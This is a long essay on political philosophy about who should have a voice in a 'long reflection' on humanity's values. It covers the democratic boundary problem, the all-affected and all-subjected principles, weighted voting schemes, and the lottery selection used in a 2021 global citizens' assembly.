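# Who gets a voice when humanity deliberates about its values: participation, representation and exit

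## What a civilization-wide moral deliberation would decide, and what it means to have a voice in it

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, deliberates about values before making irreversible choices. Its main proponents have been the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The proposal is motivated by a worry about moral error, since people in the past confidently held moral views that now look abominable. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was deeply serious about ethics but still defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good things without it. If people today are making mistakes that serious, a civilization that spreads to other stars will take them along, so it should look for them before it expands.

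Proposals differ on how long the long reflection would take and how many people it would occupy. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's remarks from two 2018 interviews. In one he imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, after humanity has cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing; in the other he mentions a million years. On the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *#72*), Ord split humanity's task into three phases: making itself safe from anything that would destroy its long-term potential, then the long reflection, then acting on its conclusions. In passages from *The Precipice* that MichaelA quotes, Ord guesses that the reflection would take centuries, with ordinary life continuing meanwhile, as it did during the Renaissance. He sees its ultimate aim as a final answer about which kind of future is best, but he thinks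 humanity could act before reaching one. Before each step that could fix the course of the future, it would need enough confidence in the broad shape of what it was aiming at.

Here, "the verdict" means the collective conclusion that such a deliberation reaches and proposes to act on. It might determine who gets to settle space, and on what terms. In a 2020 interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord asked how humanity should govern a growing number of planets, and whether the civilizations on them would need a constitution to stop them from destroying one another. In 2018, MacAskill floated the idea of giving each of 10 billion living people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade.

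The verdict might also settle which minds come into existence. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises a view MacAskill has been developing, on which further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value, so the best future contains a great variety of lives. Someone who rejects these diminishing returns may prefer to fill the universe with copies of the single best life, which would produce an almost entirely different population. Another choice, which Ord raised with Fitch, is whether all humans should go on sharing certain qualities or whether groups of them may change in different directions over centuries or millions of years.

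MacAskill has since folded the proposal into a broader one. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as an intermediate society that is "on track for a near-best future", whatever that future turns out to be. The long reflection is one candidate. Other societies might also qualify, provided they keep catastrophic risk very low, leave many futures open and let better arguments win out over time. A footnote in MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) sets the threshold at an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Another footnote drops the long timescale, because very capable AI systems might get through the thinking quickly.

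David Mathers, commenting on the essay, asked why people who have been so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's analogy is a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but can still see that an education will keep her options open. That is a fair answer for things that are useful for almost any aim, such as a low risk of catastrophe. But the teenager is choosing only for herself, while a society on its way to viatopia also has to settle how to divide power among humans, AI systems and future generations. 80,000 Hours lists this among the questions that MacAskill's idea leaves open.

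### Why taking part matters more here than in an election

In an ordinary democracy, the losing side accepts defeat partly because it can try again. Ord expects that humanity may be unable to revise some of the choices that follow the long reflection, which changes the standing of people who come later. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, report an argument by the political theorist Ludvig Beckman that present governments do not rule over future people, since future people can repeal whatever laws they inherit. The argument has some force for laws such as a tax code, but it doesn't apply to decisions that future people cannot repeal.

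Those heirs would also far outnumber the people who deliberate. Barrett and Schmidt cite a conservative estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> expected future people, roughly 10,000 for every person now alive. Every government makes decisions that affect people not yet born, as Ord pointed out to Fitch in connection with climate change. Such decisions would be the long reflection's main task, and they would partly determine who those people are.

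A verdict about values also differs from ordinary political decisions because it concerns the standards by which decisions are judged. When a parliament passes a bad budget, its critics keep their standards, and rising unemployment may later prove them right. But if a civilization raises its children by a verdict about values, or designs new minds to agree with it, there may be nobody left who is inclined to call it a mistake.

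Arden Koehler suggested to Ord that a general conversation about how the world should be might end up looking like politics, tribalism included. Ord agreed, in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, that political discourse falls well short of what he has in mind, which is a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years rather than a truce that reflects who is powerful today. He expects fights, but hopes the discussion will have a quiet stretch first, before anyone realises that they could put its conclusions into practice. That hope depends heavily on having plenty of time, which is no longer guaranteed in MacAskill's newer version. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, doubts that a long and careful reflection is the most likely outcome. He worries more that events will pass a point of no return while nobody is reflecting, in which case the question of who takes part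 would never arise.

### Five things that a voice can be

Ord described the long reflection to Fitch as a public conversation that people could join if they wished. That is an invitation to speak, and it leaves open whether those who speak have any power over the result. "Having a voice" can mean at least five things:

- being heard: a being can put arguments, testimony or complaints to those who decide, and they have to attend to them;
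- voting: its choice enters the count that fixes the verdict;
- holding a veto: its refusal is enough to block the verdict;
- being represented: someone else speaks or votes on its behalf;
- having its interests counted: those who decide give weight to what is good or bad for it, although it takes no part.

A ten-year-old in a democratic country has a voice in some ways but not others. A family court may listen to her, her parents can speak for her, and legislators are supposed to weigh her interests when they fund schools, but she has no vote or veto. Someone who will be born in 2300 has less of a voice than she does, because nobody can ask for his opinion. Ord suggests that ombudspersons with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords represent such people, with some mechanism for holding the ombudspersons to account. He describes humans as stewards for other species, on the ground that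 only humans can respond to moral argument. Stewardship by itself means only that a species' interests are counted, so a chimpanzee has no way to object if its steward misjudges them.

The five also differ in how much they are worth to the person who has them. One vote among eight billion gives very little power, while one good argument could change the whole verdict if people listen to it. A veto is the strongest protection and the hardest to hand out, because if everyone had one, anyone content with present arrangements could keep them in place forever. In *The Precipice*, Ord considers requiring a large supermajority for options that would close off many others, as constitutions often do for amendments. Such a rule would let a sizeable minority block an option, but no single person could do so alone.

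People could contribute to the long reflection without having a voice in it. When a reader asked how 10 billion people could all be made to work on moral philosophy, MichaelA replied that MacAskill might have meant to include people who help indirectly, for instance by keeping the economy moving. Those people would be helping to sustain the deliberation, but that role wouldn't entitle them to be heard or to vote.

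### Fairness and the search for errors

Philosophers defend democracy for reasons that Barrett and Schmidt call intrinsic and instrumental, and both kinds apply to the long reflection. The intrinsic reason is fairness. The verdict will shape people's lives, and deciding it without them treats them as less than equals, even if the verdict is good. The instrumental reason is that a group with more perspectives finds more errors. When Aristotle defended slavery, for example, the people best placed to tell him about its harms were the enslaved, but their testimony didn't count.

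The best-known formal argument for the second reason is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose that an odd number *n* of people vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer, that each is right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

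When *p*, each voter's chance of being right, is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. With *p* = 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. With *p* = 0.45, the larger group is almost certain to be wrong. A second result, by Lu Hong and Scott Page, gives conditions under which a diverse group outperforms a group of the ablest individuals. It also requires members to have a minimum level of competence.

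The assumption that people's errors are independent is doubtful for moral questions. A whole culture can share a blind spot, and consulting another thousand slave-owning Athenians would have done little to correct Aristotle's views on slavery. The argument from accuracy therefore supports including people whose errors differ, but only up to a point. After the first thousand or so independent voters, the next few billion add almost nothing to accuracy. The argument from fairness has no such limit, since the last person to join has the same claim as the first. The two arguments also support different kinds of voice. Hearing people out may be enough to find errors, but someone who thinks fairness requires an equal say will want them to have a vote.

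Barrett and Schmidt also discuss an argument by John Halstead that would make fairness irrelevant to the choice of procedure. He argues that nearly all the major theories of democracy accept that its intrinsic value gives way when the moral stakes are high enough, and that people should then use whichever procedure has the better results. No stakes are higher than those of the long reflection. One reply is that the procedure may be part of the result. MacAskill defines an outcome as the whole history of a society so that his idea allows for the view that a future imposed by a benevolent dictator could never be near-best. A more awkward problem for Halstead's argument is that it assumes some way of telling which results are better, when that is what people deliberating about values disagree about.

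Whether anyone could know in advance what the deliberation would decide depends partly on whether there are moral facts, meaning facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there are, some people may be better than others at finding them, and a small panel of experts could be the most accurate procedure. If the general public is right less than half the time on some hard question, including more of the public makes a correct decision less likely. For a similar reason, MacAskill worried in 2018 that dividing the universe equally might go wrong, because many people would miss the correct answer.

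There are several replies to this. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that perhaps nobody is very competent at questions about the far future, in which case experts would have little advantage and a diverse crowd might do better. Wei Dai, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, observes that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He raised this as a problem for mass deliberation, along with his view that most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well, but the disagreement is just as much a problem for anyone trying to pick the panel. MacAskill himself objects to small groups that hold power. He told 80,000 Hours that any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflecting on it, because the routes to supreme power favour people of bad character and because people without equals stop hearing criticism. He is sympathetic to the idea that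 there are moral facts, yet in 2018 he called it reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred that they supply arguments and let humans judge them, at least at first. These replies count heavily against letting a few people decide now, but they do not show that moral expertise is impossible. If a reliable way of recognising it turned up, the error-finding reason would begin to favour the experts.

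Now suppose that there are no moral facts. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) proposes that where a believer in moral facts speaks of the correct view, a sceptic can speak of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. An expert can still help her reflect by correcting a factual mistake or pointing out a contradiction, but it is much less clear what it would mean for the expert to know better than she does what to want in the end. A panel that decided in her place would be substituting its preferences for hers, and greater skill at philosophy would not make its preferences more accurate. If disagreement proves intractable, Ord's fallback is the best achievable compromise, and a compromise that excludes some of the parties omits some of the views it was supposed to reconcile.

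So if there are no moral facts, the case for giving people a voice rests mostly on fairness, and fairness is itself a weaker basis. The principle that people should have a say in what binds them becomes one more thing that many people want, and someone who does not want it is not making a mistake. Defenders of the principle can answer that the wish is very widely shared and that people left out of a settlement have little reason to keep to it. Both answers appeal to what a certain group of people want or would tolerate, so they already assume some view of who belongs to that group. This raises the boundary problem, because a group cannot vote on its own membership before it has members.

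## Who decides who takes part

Suppose the organisers of a long reflection want to decide democratically who may vote in it. They could hold a vote on the question, but first they would need a list of voters. If they write the list themselves, everything that follows depends on a choice that nobody voted for. If they put the list to a vote, they need another list of voters for that vote, and so on without end.

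Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* gives an example from ordinary politics, the Good Friday Agreement. It went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone, and an Irish nationalist would have regarded either electorate as a gerrymander. Both could be sincere democrats who disagree only about who counts as the people.

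The political theorist Frederick Whelan gave the regress its standard statement in 1983 and took it to show that democratic theory cannot settle who belongs to the group. Robert Dahl, who had complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy almost totally neglected this question, also concluded that democratic ideas give no definite answer to it. The regress would end if each vote on membership brought in more people until everybody was included. But a group can vote to stay the size it is, so nothing guarantees that outcome, as Arrhenius acknowledges, crediting the point to Wlodek Rabinowicz.

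Arrhenius thinks Whelan begs the question by assuming that a vote must determine who has a claim to take part. Perhaps some answers are better than others, and people should look for the better ones by argument. He points out that no utilitarian believes the utilitarian principle should determine what well-being is. A theory could likewise describe the ideal electorate, and people could judge real electorates by how close they come to it.

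This removes the logical problem but leaves a practical one, which is worse for the long reflection than for ordinary politics. Engineers can estimate which towns a reactor accident would reach without first resolving any ethical dispute. But a long reflection is supposed to answer questions such as whether a chimpanzee's interests matter as much as a person's, and its organisers would need those answers at the start to decide who should take part. Arrhenius acknowledges in a footnote that reasonable people will disagree about what counts as having a stake, and he considers letting everyone settle the matter in a single founding vote. He calls such a vote impossible in practice but thinks it could serve as an ideal to approximate. However, even an ideal vote would require first deciding who counts as "everyone".

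### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle is the most popular proposal for who should make up an electorate. Under this principle, you should be able to influence any collective decision that affects you. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute its appeal to this simplicity. The argument for it can be stated in four premises.

1. A collective decision can leave some beings better or worse off than another option would have left them.
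2. Anyone to whom it makes such a difference has a claim on those who decide.
3. The claim is to influence over the decision, and considerate treatment alone does not satisfy it.
4. Nothing else, such as living in the right place, is necessary for having the claim.

If all four hold, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

Support for the fourth premise comes from cases where territory is the wrong basis for deciding who takes part. Arrhenius imagines an American referendum on whether to test nuclear weapons over Nevada or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. Americans vote for the border, and if only territory matters, the vote has no democratic flaw. A real case is Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen. Swedes chose the site through their parliament, although Danes would arguably have borne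 most of the harm from a serious accident.

The second premise requires an account of which interests count. Someone may be so disgusted by his neighbour's choice of books that his own well-being suffers, but Arrhenius denies that this gives him any power over what the neighbour reads. Excluding such "nosy preferences" could, oddly, give the first generation in a centuries-long reflection a weaker claim to take part than its descendants. Most of that generation would die before anyone acted on the verdict, and their wishes about how later people live might not count as a stake. A defender of the exclusion could reply that people have a real interest in what becomes of their children and of the projects they have worked for. She would then need a way to count those wishes while still excluding wishes about what a neighbour reads.

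The third premise has attracted the most criticism. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, describes several firms bidding for a government contract. Their employees may have a great deal of money at stake, yet nobody thinks they should help to award the contract. They can, however, demand an impartial process. Of the five kinds of voice, an affected person may be entitled only to have her interests counted. Robert Nozick gives the well-known example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice deeply affects each of them, but it would be absurd to let all five vote on whom she marries.

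Arrhenius replies that influence comes in different kinds and amounts. The woman should have a veto, while the suitors may plead their case and send flowers, but she is free to ignore them. Miller thinks that defenders who reply this way have changed the meaning of the word, since a job candidate who presents her credentials to a committee is not taking part in its decision. He seems right about jobs and contracts. But a hiring committee works inside a larger society, where rejected candidates can go to court or apply elsewhere. A civilization-wide deliberation would have no larger society around it to check that it had given outsiders due weight, so people who relied on others to count their interests would be much less secure.

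### Goodin's argument about who is affected

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle covers people whose interests a decision actually affects, probably affects or possibly affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the first reading is incoherent. Song (2012) sets out Goodin's reasoning in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*. Whom a decision actually affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides, but the principle was meant to determine who should decide.

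Numbers that Arrhenius uses for a similar objection also illustrate this circle. Policy 1 gives group X 10 units and leaves group Y 10 units worse off. Policy 2 gives X 5 units and does not affect Y. If only X votes, it chooses policy 1, which harms Y, so Y should have had a vote. If Y votes too and outnumbers X, policy 2 wins and Y is unaffected, so Y was not entitled to vote. In both cases, the decision implies that the wrong electorate made it.

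Goodin concludes that the principle must cover everyone whom a decision might possibly affect. Since the choice of what goes on the ballot matters too, he extends this to every possible outcome of every question that could come up. Virtually everyone in the world would then have a right to vote on everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle can then no longer draw boundaries, which is what its supporters wanted it for.

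Arrhenius offers a way to avoid such a wide franchise. In his example, Y has 10 units at stake in the choice between the two policies, whichever one wins. The right constituency therefore depends on the options and not on the outcome, and people with nothing at stake between those options have no claim. This avoids the circularity only once somebody has fixed the options. If X puts forward two policies that would each leave Y 10 units worse off, Y has nothing at stake between them and gets no vote. Arrhenius says that a full account of influence must include influence over the agenda, and he could treat drawing up the ballot as a further decision in which Y has a stake, which would bring his view closer to Goodin's.

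For the long reflection, the two readings give almost the same answer. The options include how to use everything within humanity's reach and which minds to create, so nearly any being has something at stake. A principle that gives everyone on the planet a say is not obviously wrong for a decision that concerns the whole planet, though it is useless for planning a bus route. The more serious difficulty is that the principle also covers animals and people not yet born. People who will exist only under some outcomes pose a separate puzzle. Arrhenius's version gives more influence to those with more at stake, which would raise the question of how much weight such vast groups should have.

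### The all-subjected principle

Under the all-subjected principle, people have a right to take part in decisions that bind or coerce them. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, derives a version of this principle from the value of personal autonomy. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he holds that an autonomous life requires the right mental capacities, an adequate range of options and independence from the will of others. Coercion sometimes damages the first two and always violates the third, even when a master leaves a slave with plenty of options. He concludes that whoever coerces people owes them a justification.

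Abizadeh distinguishes liberals from democrats by the kind of justification they require for rules. Liberals ask whether the rules are in principle justifiable to every free and equal person. Democrats also require that the people under the rules have the chance to take part in making them, so an enlightened autocrat's laws can be just and still fail the democratic test. A liberal might therefore accept a small panel running the long reflection if it conscientiously weighed everyone's interests, but a democrat of this kind would not.

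Abizadeh applies the principle to borders. A state that closes its border uses police, fences and deportation against foreigners, so it owes a justification to them as well as to its citizens. He concludes that the demos, the body of people entitled to rule, has no boundary in principle. Drawing one always exercises power over the people outside it and denies them a say.

Being subject to a decision seems a narrower condition than having interests at stake in it, but how much narrower depends on what "subject" means. Arrhenius notes that anyone who went to South Africa and broke its laws would be liable to prosecution, so in one natural sense those laws bind everyone in the world. Miller answers that a hypothetical threat is not enough and that the subjection must shape a person's life. He admits that the all-subjected principle can also be too narrow, since a resident should have a say when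 the neighbourhood association decides to plant trees, although the association coerces nobody. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which they think must supplement it anyway.

A verdict about values coerces nobody until someone enforces it. If it becomes a constitution for other planets, it will bind every living human, and later generations too if they cannot repeal it. But the principle does not cover a verdict that works by shaping minds instead of threatening them. A civilization that designed its successors to agree with the verdict would never need to coerce them. Defenders could extend the principle by citing Raz's third condition, which excludes manipulation as well as coercion, but manipulation normally means interfering with a mind that already exists. It is also unclear whether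 the principle covers animals. People confine and kill them but cannot issue laws to them, so animals count as subjects only if physical force is enough.

### The case for existing states

Song objects that both principles would undermine democracy. She argues that political equality is part of what democracy is, and that it requires more than equal voting rights. Members also need real opportunities to influence decisions, and those opportunities depend on resources, information and motivation. Solidarity supports political equality, because people who feel no solidarity are unlikely to moderate their demands or pay to help those who are worse off. If each decision had its own constituency, members would have no time to build trust, and representatives would not know whom they answered to. In a single worldwide constituency, one person's voice would hardly matter. She therefore thinks democracy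 should operate within territorial states. These states could address their effects on outsiders through treaties, foreign representatives in their legislatures, and forums of randomly selected citizens from the countries concerned.

Part of this argument does not apply to the long reflection. The deliberation would be one continuing process about matters that concern all living humans, so its membership would not have to change with every question. No state could keep the effects of settling other stars within its own territory, and if each state reached its own verdict, somebody would still have to decide between them.

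The worry about size remains, but the evidence for it is mixed. Voter turnout is highest in small countries such as Malta, yet the research Song cites finds that the main difference is between very small countries and all others. Moving from a country the size of India to the whole world might therefore reduce turnout only a little. Song also discusses a statistical study by Andrew Rose, in which larger countries score higher on a standard index of democracy. She distrusts the index, which rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, long before Swiss women could vote.

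The appeal to solidarity is riskier when the boundary is not territorial. People feel little solidarity with fish and may feel none with a mind that runs on a computer. Song is writing about human societies and draws no conclusion about such beings. But if membership required fellow feeling, the beings that people find easiest to ignore would be the first to be excluded.

### More than one question, and more than one answer

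Miller shares the concern for equality and solidarity but thinks most of the debate has been too narrow. He distinguishes the domain of a decision (where and to whom it applies), its constituency (who takes part in making it) and its scope (which issues it covers). Oxford City Council makes decisions about rubbish collection in Oxford but not health services, and that is not obviously undemocratic. Ideally the three fit together. When they do not, one remedy is to let more people take part, but others are to apply the decision to fewer people or to take some issues off the agenda.

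The long reflection could affect everything humanity might reach, for as long as the effects last, but only beings that exist while it is going on can take part. Including more participants cannot close that gap, but deciding fewer questions would narrow it. Participants could decide only what cannot wait and leave the rest to those who will live with the results. However, leaving a question open also has consequences. If nobody makes rules for settling space, whoever launches first may settle it.

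In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) doubts that any single principle could determine who should make every decision. A donor chooses which charity receives his money because the money is his. A lecturer sets her own exam because that tends to produce good exams. University departments can reasonably differ over whether the whole staff or a small committee should appoint a new colleague. In each case, she argues, who should decide depends on the values behind the practice and on what is feasible. On this view, democracy is justified in some circumstances but not in others.

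Valentini tests the two principles against her own reactions to two votes in 2016. As an Italian living in Britain, she could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the American presidential election. She thought the American result would affect her more, yet her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more. She explains this by two considerations that neither principle includes: that Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, and that they had moved there on terms the referendum might cancel without their consent.

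A long reflection that followed her approach might use different constituencies for different questions. Biologists could advise on which animals feel pain, for instance, while everyone voted on how to divide resources. The approach is harder to apply to the reflection as a whole, because people would first have to agree on what it is for. Arrhenius observes that if the aim is to find moral errors, the natural test for admission is whether voters are better than chance at getting the right answer, whatever they have at stake. That test would be wrong if the aim were fairness. Valentini's point about feasibility is more useful. Nobody can enrol a person who will be born in 2300, so leaving him off the electoral roll does not wrong him, though ignoring his interests still could.

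The principles now give similar results for living humans. Everyone alive has something at stake and would be bound by any verdict with force, and territory gives no reason to exclude anyone. The remaining disputes are about future people, animals and digital minds. Future people will probably be as competent as present ones, as Arrhenius says, but they cannot take part because they don't exist yet. Animals lack the capacity to take part. A digital mind might be able to argue its own case while people still disagreed about whether it had interests. Before applying any of the principles to these beings, people must decide which of them have interests or a will that counts.

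*Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* argues that the boundary problem is a distraction in thinking about global reform. Reformers can often set it aside because they can start with an existing electorate and correct its worst exclusions. A civilization-wide deliberation has no earlier electorate to correct, so it needs another starting point.

### Starting with all living humans

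Song describes a 2010 proposal by Hans Agné that humanity as a whole should decide democratic boundaries. The organisers of a long reflection could adapt this by treating all living humans as a provisional constituency, with the power to admit others as they learn more. Someone would still have to set an age or a test of competence for voting. Apart from that, this is a fairly defensible place to stop the regress over who decides who takes part, because the founding group includes every living human and the other candidates cannot yet take part without human help.

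The proposal's weakness is that the founders control admission, and they will bring their prejudices with them. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that every people must define itself, so a religious commonwealth could exclude dissenters, or a racist one could exclude by race, and still be democratic. Dahl replied that by that standard Britain would arguably have been a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. The founders of a long reflection would also have a motive for keeping others out. If eight billion founders admitted proxies casting another eight billion votes for animals, each founder's share of the vote would halve.

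Electorates sometimes vote to share their power. Swiss men rejected votes for women in a 1959 referendum and accepted them in 1971. But even before they could vote, Swiss women could campaign, publish and argue with their husbands. Excluded animals, such as hens, have no way to tell the founders that leaving them out was a mistake.

Admissions are also hard to reverse. New members can use their votes to resist removal, and expelling beings whom a society has accepted as equals would be ugly even if accepting them was a mistake. Founders who hurry may give votes to AI systems that argue well but have no interests, and those systems could outvote beings that do. But if the founders wait too long, they may reach an irreversible verdict without the beings who had most reason to object.

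Two precautions would reduce the harm from both mistakes. The founders could settle admissions before any irreversible decision, so that anyone admitted late could still take part in it. They could also admit doubtful cases in stages, beginning with a right to be heard. Song describes a similar arrangement for foreigners, whose representatives would speak in another state's legislature without voting there, and warns that powerful states might treat them as tokens. Settling admissions first also has a drawback, because anyone who disliked the likely verdict could delay it indefinitely by proposing new candidates for membership.

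### Including those who could break the agreement

Another way out of the regress is to define the constituency as everyone whose cooperation is necessary for a stable agreement. This would need no founding vote, because the distribution of power would determine who they are. It makes practical sense, since a settlement that a nuclear-armed state rejects may not last long, however fair it is.

This rule leaves out the powerless. In the example with two groups, if Y cannot resist, X has no need to give it a seat and will choose the policy that leaves Y 10 units worse off. Animals, future people and many of the poorest people alive cannot threaten to withdraw their cooperation. The rule would also encourage groups to acquire the means to cause damage, since that would earn them a place. A group that later lost those means would lose its place.

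Many powerful people care about others and might speak for them, but those others would then depend on a favour that the powerful could withdraw. A constituency chosen for its bargaining power would most likely produce a truce among the powerful, which is what Ord hoped to avoid.

A group's power to stop the deliberation is a good reason to negotiate with that group, but it does not show that weaker groups have no claim to take part. Starting with all living humans is therefore the better answer to who ought to take part, even if the organisers must also bargain with the powerful to get the process going. The danger is that the powerful may demand, in return for cooperating, a rule that bars anyone else from joining.

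## How eight billion living people could take part

If all eight billion living people spoke for one minute each, one after another, it would take about 15,200 years, longer than the 10,000 years MacAskill once imagined for the whole debate. The queue would also keep growing, because about 526,000 people would speak each year while roughly 130 million were born.

Eight billion people could meet at the same time in 800 million groups of ten and finish in an afternoon, without waiting in one long queue to speak. But each person would hear only nine others, and somebody would still have to combine 800 million conversations into one verdict. Any workable scheme therefore leaves the last stages to a fairly small number of people. The main options are elected delegates, delegates of states and people chosen by lot, and any of these groups could use the results of wide consultation.

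### Elected delegates

In an elected world parliament of 1,000 members, each member would represent eight million people, about ten times as many as a member of the US House of Representatives. Voters could pick someone who shared their values and vote her out if she disappointed them.

A small group's success would depend on where its members lived. Eight million people in one region could fill a district and win its seat. If the same eight million were spread evenly across all 1,000 districts, they would make up 0.1% of the voters in each and win no seats. Proportional representation, with the whole world as a single district, would give them a seat if they all voted for the same party. It would do little for people too poor or too disorganised to form a party. People whose governments do not allow free elections would probably get a delegate their government had picked.

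Revel (2023), in *How to Open Representative Democracy to the Future?*, examines a scheme with no districts or losing candidates, in which anyone may volunteer as a representative and everyone else nominates one or more volunteers. Each volunteer's vote counts in proportion to the nominations she receives. A citizen could name different people for different issues, such as an economist for trade and an imam for ethics. Revel warns that the assembly could become enormous and that a few heavily weighted members could control it. At world scale, for example, a celebrity might collect 100 million nominations.

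### Delegates of states

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India about 1.45 billion, so a Tuvaluan's share of a vote is about 145,000 times as large as an Indian's. The 97 least populous members, where less than 5% of humanity lives, could outvote the rest.

Giving countries votes in proportion to population would shift the advantage to the most populous ones. According to the population shares listed in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), China, India, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria together have just under 52% of the world's people, so these seven governments could outvote all the others.

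In 1946 the British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a rule that falls between the two. Suppose that each delegate votes as the majority at home wishes. One citizen's vote then makes a difference at home only when the other voters split evenly. If *n* people vote as though they were tossing coins, the chance of that is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}},$$

which shrinks with the square root of the population. Take three states with 1, 4 and 9 million voters. A voter's chance of tipping the result at home is about 1 in 1,250 in the smallest state, 1 in 2,500 in the middle one and 1 in 3,760 in the largest. A voter in the largest state is a third as likely to sway her delegate as a voter in the smallest, so her delegate needs three times the power for the two voters to have equal influence on the final result. Penrose's rule accordingly gives the states 1, 2 and 3 votes. With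 votes by population they would have 1, 4 and 9, and the largest state could win every time without an ally. Under Penrose's rule, India would have about 380 votes for each one of Tuvalu's.

A state's share of the votes is only a rough guide to its power, especially among so few states. With 1, 2 and 3 votes, the two smaller states are equally powerful, because neither can win without the largest. A more serious weakness is the assumption that people vote like independent coin tosses. People in one country share schools, newspapers and histories, so their opinions are not independent. If 52% of a large country reliably favours one side, no single voter there has a real chance of deciding the vote, and the reason for using square roots no longer holds.

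None of these weightings helps people whose government is against them. A persecuted minority would have a delegate who voted for its persecutors' views, whether he cast one vote or 380, and stateless people would have no delegate.

### Drawing lots

A lottery does not depend on governments or parties. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from the whole of humanity, large groups would come out close to their true share: women would get between about 470 and 530 seats nineteen times out of twenty. Small groups would depend on luck. A group that forms 0.1% of humanity can expect one seat on average, but the chance that it gets none is

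$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

That group has eight million members, more than the population of Denmark. If humanity consisted of 1,000 such groups, about 370 of them would typically have nobody in the room. An assembly of 3,000 would cut each group's risk to 5%, while in an assembly of 100 it would be 90%. One member in 1,000 rarely decides a vote, but she may be the only person there who can explain what a proposal would do to people like her. (Reserved seats would guarantee her a place, though they belong with other ways of protecting minorities.)

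Revel cites a finding that typically only 2 to 5% of the people organisers contact are willing to serve, and those who are willing differ from the rest of the population. Organisers usually correct for this with stratified sampling. They invite a large pool, sort the volunteers by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and select from each category in proportion to its share of the population. If a fifth of adults are under 25, then 200 of the 1,000 seats go to people under 25, even if relatively few of them volunteered.

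This takes luck out of the result for every characteristic on the organisers' list. It can't correct for characteristics they left off or for differences within a category. If only young farmers who already enjoy politics accept, the assembly will have no other young farmers. The list must also be short, because ten yes-or-no characteristics already make 1,024 combinations, more than there are seats. Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, complains that most citizens' assemblies fall short of being statistically representative, particularly when race, gender, class and disability are considered in combination.

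Quotas also make people's chances of selection unequal, because a volunteer from a category in which hardly anyone volunteers is much more likely to get a seat. Revel describes algorithms that reduce this inequality by making the lowest individual chance as high as the quotas allow. But algorithms can't determine which characteristics should have quotas. Deciding whether an assembly on humanity's values should mirror the world's religions as well as its age groups is a smaller version of the boundary problem.

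### The assemblies of 2021 and 2026

Organisers have twice chosen the members of a global citizens' assembly by lottery. For the first assembly, in 2021, an algorithm picked 100 points on the map, with populous places more likely to be chosen. The points fell in 49 countries, including 18 each in China and India. Local organisations found four to six candidates near each point, 675 in all. A second lottery then chose one person per point, so that the 100 members matched humanity in gender, age, education and opinion on climate change. They met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks to discuss how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively, and presented a declaration at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow.

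On most of these measures the match was close. About 32% of members had said that climate change was not a global crisis, against a target of 33%. Yet when Curato and colleagues analysed the small-group discussions, they found no climate denial and none of the deep criticism of capitalism that is common among climate activists. One possible reason, they suggest, is that the expert committee had put aside ideas such as "degrowth" in favour of action within five years. Someone who answers "no" to a survey question isn't necessarily a denier, but a third of the members had doubts of some kind and the discussions barely reflected them. A long reflection could have the same problem if the people who prepared its reading list shared a blind spot.

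Some of what members said was also lost in translation. English was the common language, and 64% of members needed a translator. Some translators reduced long personal stories to a sentence, and one member from South Asia noticed a man giving his own opinions instead of those of the woman he was translating for. Taking part was also much harder for some people than for others. A woman in South America travelled twelve kilometres by motorbike to join the sessions, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

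The draw was less random than it looked. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between local recruiters and candidates, but during a pandemic, and in cities where approaching strangers is dangerous, some recruiters turned to friends and colleagues. That favoured people who already had links to charities. Curato, one of the evaluators, had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluators were not complete outsiders. They also chose to interview mainly disadvantaged members, so their report may overstate how common the difficulties were.

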